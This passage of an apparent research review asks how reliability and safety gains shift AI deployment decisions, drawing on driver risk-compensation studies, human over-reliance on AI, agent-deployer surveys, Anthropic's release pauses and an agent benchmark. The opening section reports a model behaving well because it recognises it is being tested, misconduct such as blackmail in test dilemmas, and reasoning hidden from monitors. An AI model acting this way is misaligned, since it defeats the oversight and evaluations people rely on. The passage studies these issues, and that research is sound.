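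A perfect score on a behaviour test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of a set of tests, partly for this reason. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress some of this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. For such a model, moving from testing to real use is a distribution shift. Reading models' written reasoning may become less helpful, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

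Plaut and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs in CoinRun by letting the agent ask a supervisor for help when a detector flagged something new. Asking for help improved the agent's results, but detectors that relied on its internal activity triggered requests only after it had made a mistake. Further checks suggested that this activity did not represent the coin. The agent could succeed during training by running right, so it did not need to learn what a coin was, and moving the coin changed nothing that those detectors could measure.

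This is a serious limit on using detection to make systems safe. A detector can catch a wrongly generalised goal only if what it measures differs between the right goal and the wrong one. The blackmail test may be hard for the same reason, since most of what the model reads in it is ordinary office email.

### How competence and conduct affect harm

Robust competence mainly makes a product usable. A hospital soon notices when a classifier fails on its slides, and a company notices when an agent gets stuck on unfamiliar websites. Neither will pay for the product until somebody fixes it, so Critch's worry about faster deployment applies most directly to robust competence.

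An owner can find misconduct easier to tolerate than incompetence, because other people may bear the harm. A sales agent that deceives customers may look like a success for a while. In the threshold model, if a developer gives conduct no weight in deciding when to launch, better conduct doesn't change the launch date, and users get the full benefit. So the case for this research is strongest where developers care least about conduct, although those developers are also the least likely to adopt the results. If bad conduct is delaying the launch, as some participants in the RLHF dispute believed it was for early chatbots, better conduct brings the launch forward, just as better competence would.

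Competence can also increase the harm from bad conduct. An agent that attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts, would commit two harmful acts per 100,000 tasks. If robustness research raised its success rate on unfamiliar computer systems to four-fifths, it would commit eight without trying any more often. Halving the attempts would reduce that to four. Christiano's defence of robustness research, that developers need a property P to last after release, is most persuasive when P concerns conduct.

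The distinction matters much less for narrow systems. When a tumour classifier misses a tumour, the loss of skill directly harms the patient. The same is true of a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian. An AI agent can also do damage through incompetence, for example by deleting the wrong files because it misread a folder name. Resisting jailbreaks requires both, since the model has to understand what a disguised request is for and then decline it.

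### From test scores to deployment decisions

Laboratory experiments usually compare two versions of a system on the same inputs. The scores don't measure how the better version will be used, because the experiment leaves out how an owner would react to the improvement. Measures of effective robustness have the same limit. They can divide a classifier's 16-point gain on unfamiliar slides into 12 points of general improvement and 4 points of extra robustness, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier sees the whole 16-point gain.

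Test rates also can't be used directly in the formula for total harm. A 22% rate of misconduct applies to dilemmas that researchers wrote to tempt the model. If a comparable temptation came up once in a million real tasks, that rate would mean about one act of misconduct per 4.5 million tasks, or about one per 4,500 if it came up once in a thousand. Both frequencies are hypothetical, and the real one will change as companies give agents more access and longer tasks.

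A benchmark also doesn't measure whether a fix changes a launch date. If a known failure is the last thing holding up a release, and automated researchers fix it in days when a human team would have needed two months, the release can happen almost two months earlier.

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5. The methods may have improved how the models behave for users, let Anthropic release them earlier, or both. Measuring each effect would require knowing when Anthropic would have released those models without the methods. Those dates can't be inferred from the fall from 22% to about 1%.

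## How people respond when a system becomes safer or more reliable

Researchers have measured how people respond to safety gains in several settings, and they have studied drivers the longest. A driver who compensates for a safety device gives up some of its protection by going faster, following other cars more closely or paying less attention.

### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1975), argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 and projected what would have happened without the rules. He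 concluded that the rules had not lowered the death rate on the roads, that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged only property had become more common. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews this study and many later ones.

In Peltzman's model, drivers get speed and thrills in exchange for a higher chance of dying. A safety device lowers that price, so they drive harder. The model doesn't predict how much harder, which is why the size of the effect has to come from data. It can be written as

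offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm / reduction expected if behaviour stayed the same)

Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 25%. If deaths fall by only 15%, 40% of the expected reduction has been lost, which is a partial offset. The offset is full (100%) if deaths don't change, and more than full (120%) if they rise by 5%. Peltzman found a full offset for total deaths. Similarly, a developer with a fixed reliability bar uses up the whole gain by launching earlier.

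The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that a full offset is normal in the long run. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. The usual example is Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply while drivers felt unsafe, but the accident rate returned to its old level within about a year. Critics object that Wilde never explained how to measure anyone's target, which makes the theory hard to test.

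### How large the offset is

Peltzman's result has not held up well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research that found seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but much larger engineering benefits. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset, although Garbacz's later studies of seat belts did find some. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated a large offset, but imprecisely.

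Seat-belt laws provide some of the clearest figures. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. In the United States, Evans and Graham found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, they also found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths. (These percentages apply to groups of different sizes, so they can't simply be subtracted from each other.)

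Most tests have found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety features by driving less safely, as Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note, but those tests used aggregate data such as national totals, which can't connect a driver's behaviour to that driver's own car. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* reports on research with 1,307 individual drivers, in which riskier driving cancelled the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Carmakers replied that the sample was too small and that their own findings contradicted the research.

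Some evidence from motor racing suggests that changes in driver behavior can fully offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

The evidence that riskier behaviour more than cancels out a safety gain is weaker. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found overcompensation in a simulation, but only for specific driver behaviours. Vrolix also describes a study of 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard. Injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of the models, but a follow-up that compared four pairs of consecutive years found an increase in only two of the pairs.

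### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They had performed well in tests but were uncommon when researchers in Munich began a trial with taxi drivers. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that the researchers randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

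The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often caused situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of the same company's records, the two groups had similar numbers of accidents of similar severity, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

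A US government study of ordinary drivers got a very different result. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, one with ABS and one without. They found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The instruments did record the expected differences between age groups, so the method could detect a change in driving style.

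Both results could be right. In a 1998 telephone survey for the same programme, many drivers didn't know what ABS did or whether their car had it, and people are unlikely to compensate for a device they don't notice. Taxi drivers, however, spend all day in their cars and have a reason to finish trips quickly.

Accident records leave it unclear whether drivers take more risks when their cars have antilock brakes (ABS). One analysis that Mazzae and colleagues cite found that ABS cut fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but that fatal crashes in which a single car left the road rose by 28%. *The antilock braking system anomaly* gives risk compensation and incorrect use of the brakes as two proposed explanations for such increases. By 1996–98, the extra risk to occupants of ABS cars had shrunk considerably, which is easier to explain if drivers had learned to use the brakes than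 if they had permanently started driving more dangerously.

### People who check an AI's work

Automation can also lead people to stop watching. Vrolix describes a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Drivers who used it went no faster and followed no more closely than when driving manually, but when the system failed, four of the 12 ran into the car ahead.

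Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same problem for people who work with AI. A person can accept the AI's answer or work to find the right one, and does the work only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. If checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%, the person checks an AI that is wrong 12% of the time, and no errors get through. If the AI's error rate falls to 8%, the person stops checking and all of those errors get through, a number that then falls only if the AI improves further.

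To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select the candidates with enough mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the candidates' real scores. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others received recommendations that were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, and the remaining 32 counted.

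Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those given one that was 75% accurate, and they followed its advice more often. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups is not statistically significant. The groups differ significantly only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were.

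The AI therefore improved by ten points without any visible improvement in the final decisions. Collins points out that recruiters who simply accepted the better AI's advice would have scored 85%, so inattention can't be the whole reason. Since they scored 74.4%, they must have overruled it in at least a tenth of cases, and they were usually wrong to do so. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more confident about the drop in time and effort. The drop is better supported, and it is more relevant to tasks in which human review is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

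Larger and newer studies support the same conclusion, though less directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If a more reliable system improves people's opinion of AI, they may correct fewer of the errors it still makes.

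*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

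Dissanayake and colleagues didn't compare better and worse agents, so their experiment can't measure how much checking declines as an agent improves. But it suggests that a robustness method that removes mostly visible failures may also make people less likely to find the silent ones, because visible failures prompt people to look more closely. The failure rate would fall, but the average harm per failure could rise.

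### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play competing companies. They recruited participants online between June 2024 and July 2025, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

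A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table's last column applies that rule to the average share of Unsafe choices.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Chance of a setback for a winner with that share |
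|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

Lowering the maximum risk works like a safety improvement because it makes the same choices less dangerous. Cutting it from 90% to 60% did not detectably lead players to choose Unsafe more often. Cutting it from 60% to 10% would have lowered the chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% if players had behaved the same way. They chose Unsafe more often, so the chance was 6.4%, which offset only about 3% of the expected reduction. Even this may be an overestimate, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later and recruited a different mix of nationalities. Once they controlled for such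 differences, the effect of maximum risk was no longer significant.

The opponent's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests, because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han describe it as an association, not proof of cause and effect. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. If only the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

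Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more cautious people would be without one. As in the formal race models, a player's choice depended heavily on the other player's.

### Can drivers and players stand in for companies?

Recruiters and programmers are more like an AI company's customers than the company itself. If customers check a more reliable system less, that effect comes on top of anything the company has already done in response to the improvement, such as launching sooner. Drivers are more like the company, because they decide how hard to push a machine that has become safer. The players in the race were told to act as companies, but they were individuals competing for £2 over about nine rounds, and their setbacks hurt nobody else.

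Vrolix, drawing on work by Hedlund, writes that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it. AI companies meet the first three conditions more fully than most drivers do, because they test reliability before release and can earn money by launching earlier or entering a new market.

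Competition strengthens that motive. Racing drivers and Munich taxi drivers, who had reasons to go faster, offset roughly all of the safety gain, while no offset was detectable among the ordinary drivers in the American road study. A company with close rivals looks more like the first two groups, but three studies that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a general rule.

Liability, by contrast, gives AI companies a reason to take more care. Economists have long worried that insured drivers take less care because someone else pays for part of the damage. An AI company is in a similar position when its failures mainly hurt users or the public, and liability makes it pay for more of that harm. Reputation can have the same effect, but only for failures that customers notice, and the programmers missed many of the silent ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that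 how much people over-rely on automation seems to depend on how accountable they are.

Compulsory testing limits a company's freedom to release a worse system. But if the test has a fixed pass mark, the company has a fixed standard of reliability to meet, as Critch assumed.

The type of safety measure may also matter. According to Vrolix, several researchers found that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents, such as ABS, than for measures that reduce injuries, such as airbags. If companies behave the same way, they would compensate more for training that prevents failures than for safeguards that limit the damage. The Formula One study found the reverse, as drivers responded more to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed. Racing drivers know how well their cars protect them in a crash, and a company that knows its safeguards equally well might also count on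 them when deciding what to release.

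## What deployers say decides a deployment

Critch offered no data for his claim that reliability dominates deployment decisions. Since then, researchers have asked people who build AI agents what limits their projects, and Anthropic has explained several decisions to release or hold back a model. Reliability matters a great deal in these accounts, but teams give up other qualities to get it, mainly autonomy and range of tasks.

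### A survey of agents in use

From April to November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main survey results cover 86 agents in full production or in a pilot with real users. Respondents could skip any question, so each figure comes from a smaller group.

| Answer about a deployed agent | Share | People who answered |
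|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 |
| Slow responses are a critical obstacle | 15% | 27 |
| A response may take minutes or longer | 66% | 53 |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 |
| A main aim is higher productivity | 80% | 66 |
| A main aim is lower risk | 12% | 66 |

The 38% figure comes closest to testing Critch's claim, but it represents only 11 of 29 people. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 56%. "Core technical performance" also includes response times, coping with more users and shortages of computing power, as well as reliability. Someone whose agent was too slow would have given the same answer as someone whose agent was often wrong, and Critch and Christiano disagreed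 about the balance between speed and reliability.

The interviews support Pan and colleagues' view that reliability is the main difficulty. But the hardest quality to achieve doesn't necessarily matter most in a launch decision. Reliability may be a team's main difficulty because its agent is already fast and cheap enough.

Reliability often seems to be the only requirement a product has yet to meet. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams didn't need answers in real time. An agent that takes five minutes can still be more than ten times as fast as a busy colleague, and teams said running costs were negligible next to the pay of the medical staff and engineers whose time the agents saved. In the version of the threshold model with separate minimums, a product like this has met its minimums for speed and cost but not for reliability, so a robustness gain would bring its launch forward. Two teams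 building voice agents struggled to match the speed of human conversation. In the same model, a robustness gain wouldn't bring their launches forward, so their users would get its full benefit.

The main results could be skewed because they cover only agents that reached users. If teams had abandoned many agents for being too slow, the remaining teams would report few problems with speed, even though speed had decided which projects survived. Pan and colleagues also analysed the full set of responses, which adds prototypes, research systems and retired agents, and complaints about speed were roughly as common there. That is somewhat reassuring, but they don't say how many projects teams abandoned, or why. They also recruited largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents.

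### How unreliable agents reach users

A team whose agent isn't reliable enough to do a whole job can launch it for part of the job. One interviewed team automates the paperwork for getting insurers to approve medical treatment. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It works independently within each task but can't change the order. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows like this. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that team ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage the live system.

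Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages and writes bug reports, and engineers then decide what to change. In the survey, 52% of agents mainly served the company's employees. Interviewed teams said they launched internally first because mistakes there had less serious consequences and colleagues could easily step in.

These restrictions affect different parts of the formula for total harm. Read-only access and human review reduce the average harm per failure, though human review may help less than teams hope, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed silent defects in an agent's code. A launch limited to employees reduces the number of uses. Limiting the number of steps reduces the failure rate, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps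 without an error 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36%.

Of the deployed agents, 47% ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in. Teams allowed longer runs in prototypes and research systems. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, thought such limits reflected real weaknesses, since the best model in their December 2025 test failed about 40% of 150 simulated workplace tasks. Models have improved a lot since then.

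Teams therefore weigh several qualities, as Christiano suggested, and they accept less autonomy and narrower tasks in return for reliability. But they could do this and still have a fixed reliability bar. Suppose a team requires 80% of runs to finish without an error. With 98% reliability per step, it can allow runs of 11 steps. If research halves the error rate per step, it can allow 22. Each run then fails about as often as before, and the launch date may not have changed, because the team used the gain to give the agent more autonomy. Users still benefit if the amount of work stays the same, since it takes half as many runs and produces half as many failed ones, but they lose that benefit if the owner gives the agent twice as much work.

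Most of the interviewed teams couldn't apply a rule this precise. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product with real users. The insurance team learns of some mistakes only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval. A team that measures so little may not notice a robustness gain of a few points. If it doesn't, it won't launch earlier because of the gain, and users get the full benefit.

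### What robustness research can change for these teams

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system, including its workflows, permissions and checks, than through new algorithms. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. Teams found that extra training took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Many robustness methods change how a model is trained, so most of these teams can't apply them directly. This limits how much the research can improve their products or speed up their launches.

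Robustness research can still help deployers indirectly. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from outside developers, so when a developer trains a more robust model, every team that upgrades to it can benefit. But upgrading is also risky, because teams build their instructions and tests around the behaviour of a particular model, and a new one can break an agent even if it is more capable overall. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones for this reason.

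Better calibration could help some teams more directly. Two of them had a language model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers. They sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the others. With more accurate scores, the experts could catch more mistakes in the same time, which would make the product more reliable for users. The team could instead use fewer experts and keep reliability the same.

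### Companies that need proof

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found similar restrictions in software engineering, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At seven of the companies, the most advanced AI in regular use was an assistant for tasks such as writing code and documentation. Four had agents that handled bounded tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together under human direction. Four of the 12 had experimental systems that were more advanced than what they used in production.

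Practitioners said that agents lacked information scattered across the company and produced output that varied in ways tests couldn't fully check. They also said agents did worse on internal programming languages and hardware tools that rarely appear in training data. This last problem is a distribution shift, so robustness research could help with it directly.

Confidentiality was another obstacle. It often led companies to run smaller models on their own machines, even though these were less capable than the large ones available over the internet. A company that cared only about reliability would have no reason to do this. For these companies, confidentiality was a separate requirement, and more reliability couldn't make up for failing to meet it.

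One company that makes safety-regulated products built an experimental group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements for a person to evaluate. But for safety-related work, the company needed documented limits on how a tool behaves, which it couldn't produce for a system whose output varies. A participant said that you have to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before you can use it in daily work.

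This company needs more than higher reliability. If a training method cuts the agents' error rate but doesn't help engineers document when the agents fail, the company still can't use them, and the method affects neither the launch date nor the users. Research on detecting failures or proving limits on them could have a much larger effect, because it could bring the launch forward and the company would also know more about the system it was launching.

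All four companies with bounded agents had people verify the output, and one safety-regulated company required two reviewers for code. At the companies that used only assistants, two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was quicker than checking and fixing the AI's. A lower error rate saves little review time if someone still has to read every line, so a company saves a lot of time only if it drops the review and accepts the risk that more errors get through.

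Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and seven of the 12 companies were large, so their study can't show how common these obstacles are. Companies also helped fund both interview studies.

### Anthropic's conditions for release

Developers of the most capable models face a different decision, because a model that works well can be dangerous if people misuse it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software infrastructure. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less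 than three months after the restricted release.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests, for example about hacking or biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. As a result, they also flag harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. On average, they flag fewer than 5% of sessions. If one session in a thousand involved attempted misuse (an invented figure), as many as 49 out of 50 flagged sessions would be false alarms.

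Anthropic also offered the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic therefore applies its threshold to a model together with its safeguards and users. Similarly, the agent teams accepted more risk when their users were colleagues.

These decisions imply that deployment requires a minimum level of protection against misuse, however capable the model is. Anthropic reached that minimum sooner by making the model less useful for some purposes. It plans to narrow the classifiers as they improve, so at least part of any further progress will go towards reducing false alarms rather than strengthening protection. Anthropic says better safeguards made the public launch possible, which is close to what Critch predicted.

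But the price had also changed since April, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. Computing capacity affected the rollout too. Anthropic planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity. In its statement, Anthropic didn't say when it would have launched Fable 5 if the safeguards had been ready earlier.

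A company can set a strict standard and still misjudge whether a system meets it. Later that month, Anthropic suspended access to both models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they were back by 1 July, and that Fable 5 had a new classifier to block a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

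In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes the essay on the delays to release and internal use, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the delay to training.

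| What Anthropic delayed | What it wanted first |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Anthropic's reasons all concern what a highly competent model might do for a malicious user or on its own initiative, not whether the model is robustly competent. The agent teams, by contrast, worried that their agents would get the work wrong. Anthropic says it gives a lot of weight to conduct and misuse, so better classifiers would probably bring its next release forward.

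Amodei's explanation of the release pause also implies a standard that rises with capability, since he wrote that the classifiers were not yet at the standard "that we believe more capable models require". He doesn't say in the essay how Anthropic sets that standard, but one simple rule would be to keep expected harm constant. Suppose the classifiers miss one misuse attempt in 1,000, and a new model would make each successful attempt ten times as harmful. To keep expected harm the same, they could then miss only one in 10,000. Under that rule, research on classifiers allows the company to release more capable models but doesn't reduce the expected harm from misuse. Expected harm would fall if the company raised its standard faster than the danger grew.

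Amodei wants the law to include a similar condition. Ortutay quotes his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to CyberScoop, he prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Companies could go ahead with their next model once they had improved safety enough, so safety research would bring deployment forward by design. Whether total harm rose or fell would depend on how large an improvement the law required.

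Anthropic also has something to gain from giving safety as its reason. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond to this reputation too. Its shares rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious. To an outsider, a company waiting for better classifiers looks much like one waiting for more computing capacity. Anthropic was short of capacity in June, but these accounts give no evidence that this contributed to the pause in November.

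## Measured reliability of language models and agents at each release

Outsiders can't easily check why a company chose a launch date, but they can test the models it releases. If developers launch at a fixed level of reliability, as Critch more or less assumed, each new model should be about as reliable at launch as the last. If developers weigh reliability alongside other qualities that are also improving, reliability at launch should rise. The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of these predictions, though they didn't design it as one.

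### How the study scores an agent

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The study used 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. People typically get more than 90% of such questions right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

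Each agent attempted every task five times. It also attempted the tasks with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. The twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Quality | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
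| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faulty tools ÷ normal success rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with altered formats ÷ normal success rate |
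| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
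| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it does |

The consistency score is the average of outcome, actions and resources, with the two action metrics sharing one place. The robustness score is the average of its three ratios, each capped at 1. For predictability, only the Brier score counts, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Then

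overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Safety has a separate score, which is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95.

An agent gets a higher Brier score if it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. If it reported 95% confidence for its successes and 30% for its failures, it would score 0.97.

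The outcome metric scores a model 1 if it fails a task every time, the same as if it always succeeds, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. A new model that sometimes solves a task its predecessor always failed will therefore score as less consistent on that task. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways of solving a task, but also note that weak models can score well on hard tasks by failing every time.

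### Small gains over two years

Success rates rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some measures showed clear progress. Newer models' stated confidence matched their results better, especially for Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong refunds and charges remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model.

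Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stalled or got worse on GAIA. If a model has good calibration but poor discrimination, its confidence scores may correctly indicate that it fails about 30% of its tasks without showing which ones. A team that wants to send doubtful answers to an expert needs good discrimination.

If reliability means the share of tasks an agent gets right, it rose, which counts against the simplest version of a fixed threshold. Critch could reply that benchmark tasks stay the same, whereas customers give better models harder work. A developer might hold reliability constant on the work customers currently want done, and reliability on older tasks would then rise with every release.

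The trend also covers different kinds of products. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, is in the category of small models optimised for speed and cost. Its developer may have accepted lower reliability for a lower price, so the trend across all 15 models may not match the trend in any company's best models. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark. They turned off a major source of randomness where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

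### The robustness results

Two of the three robustness metrics were close to their maximum for most models, partly because the tests were mild. In the fault test, a fifth of tool calls hit a fault such as a timeout or a server error. But according to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that all three retries fail is about 10%, so the agent had to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls.

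The environment test changed the format of data but not its meaning. For example, it renamed the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and changed 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out larger disruptions, such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool.

Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. A language model rewrote each task five times in the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording does less harm on τ-bench because only a few actions are valid there, while GAIA uses the open web, where a small misreading can lead an agent to start an entirely different search.

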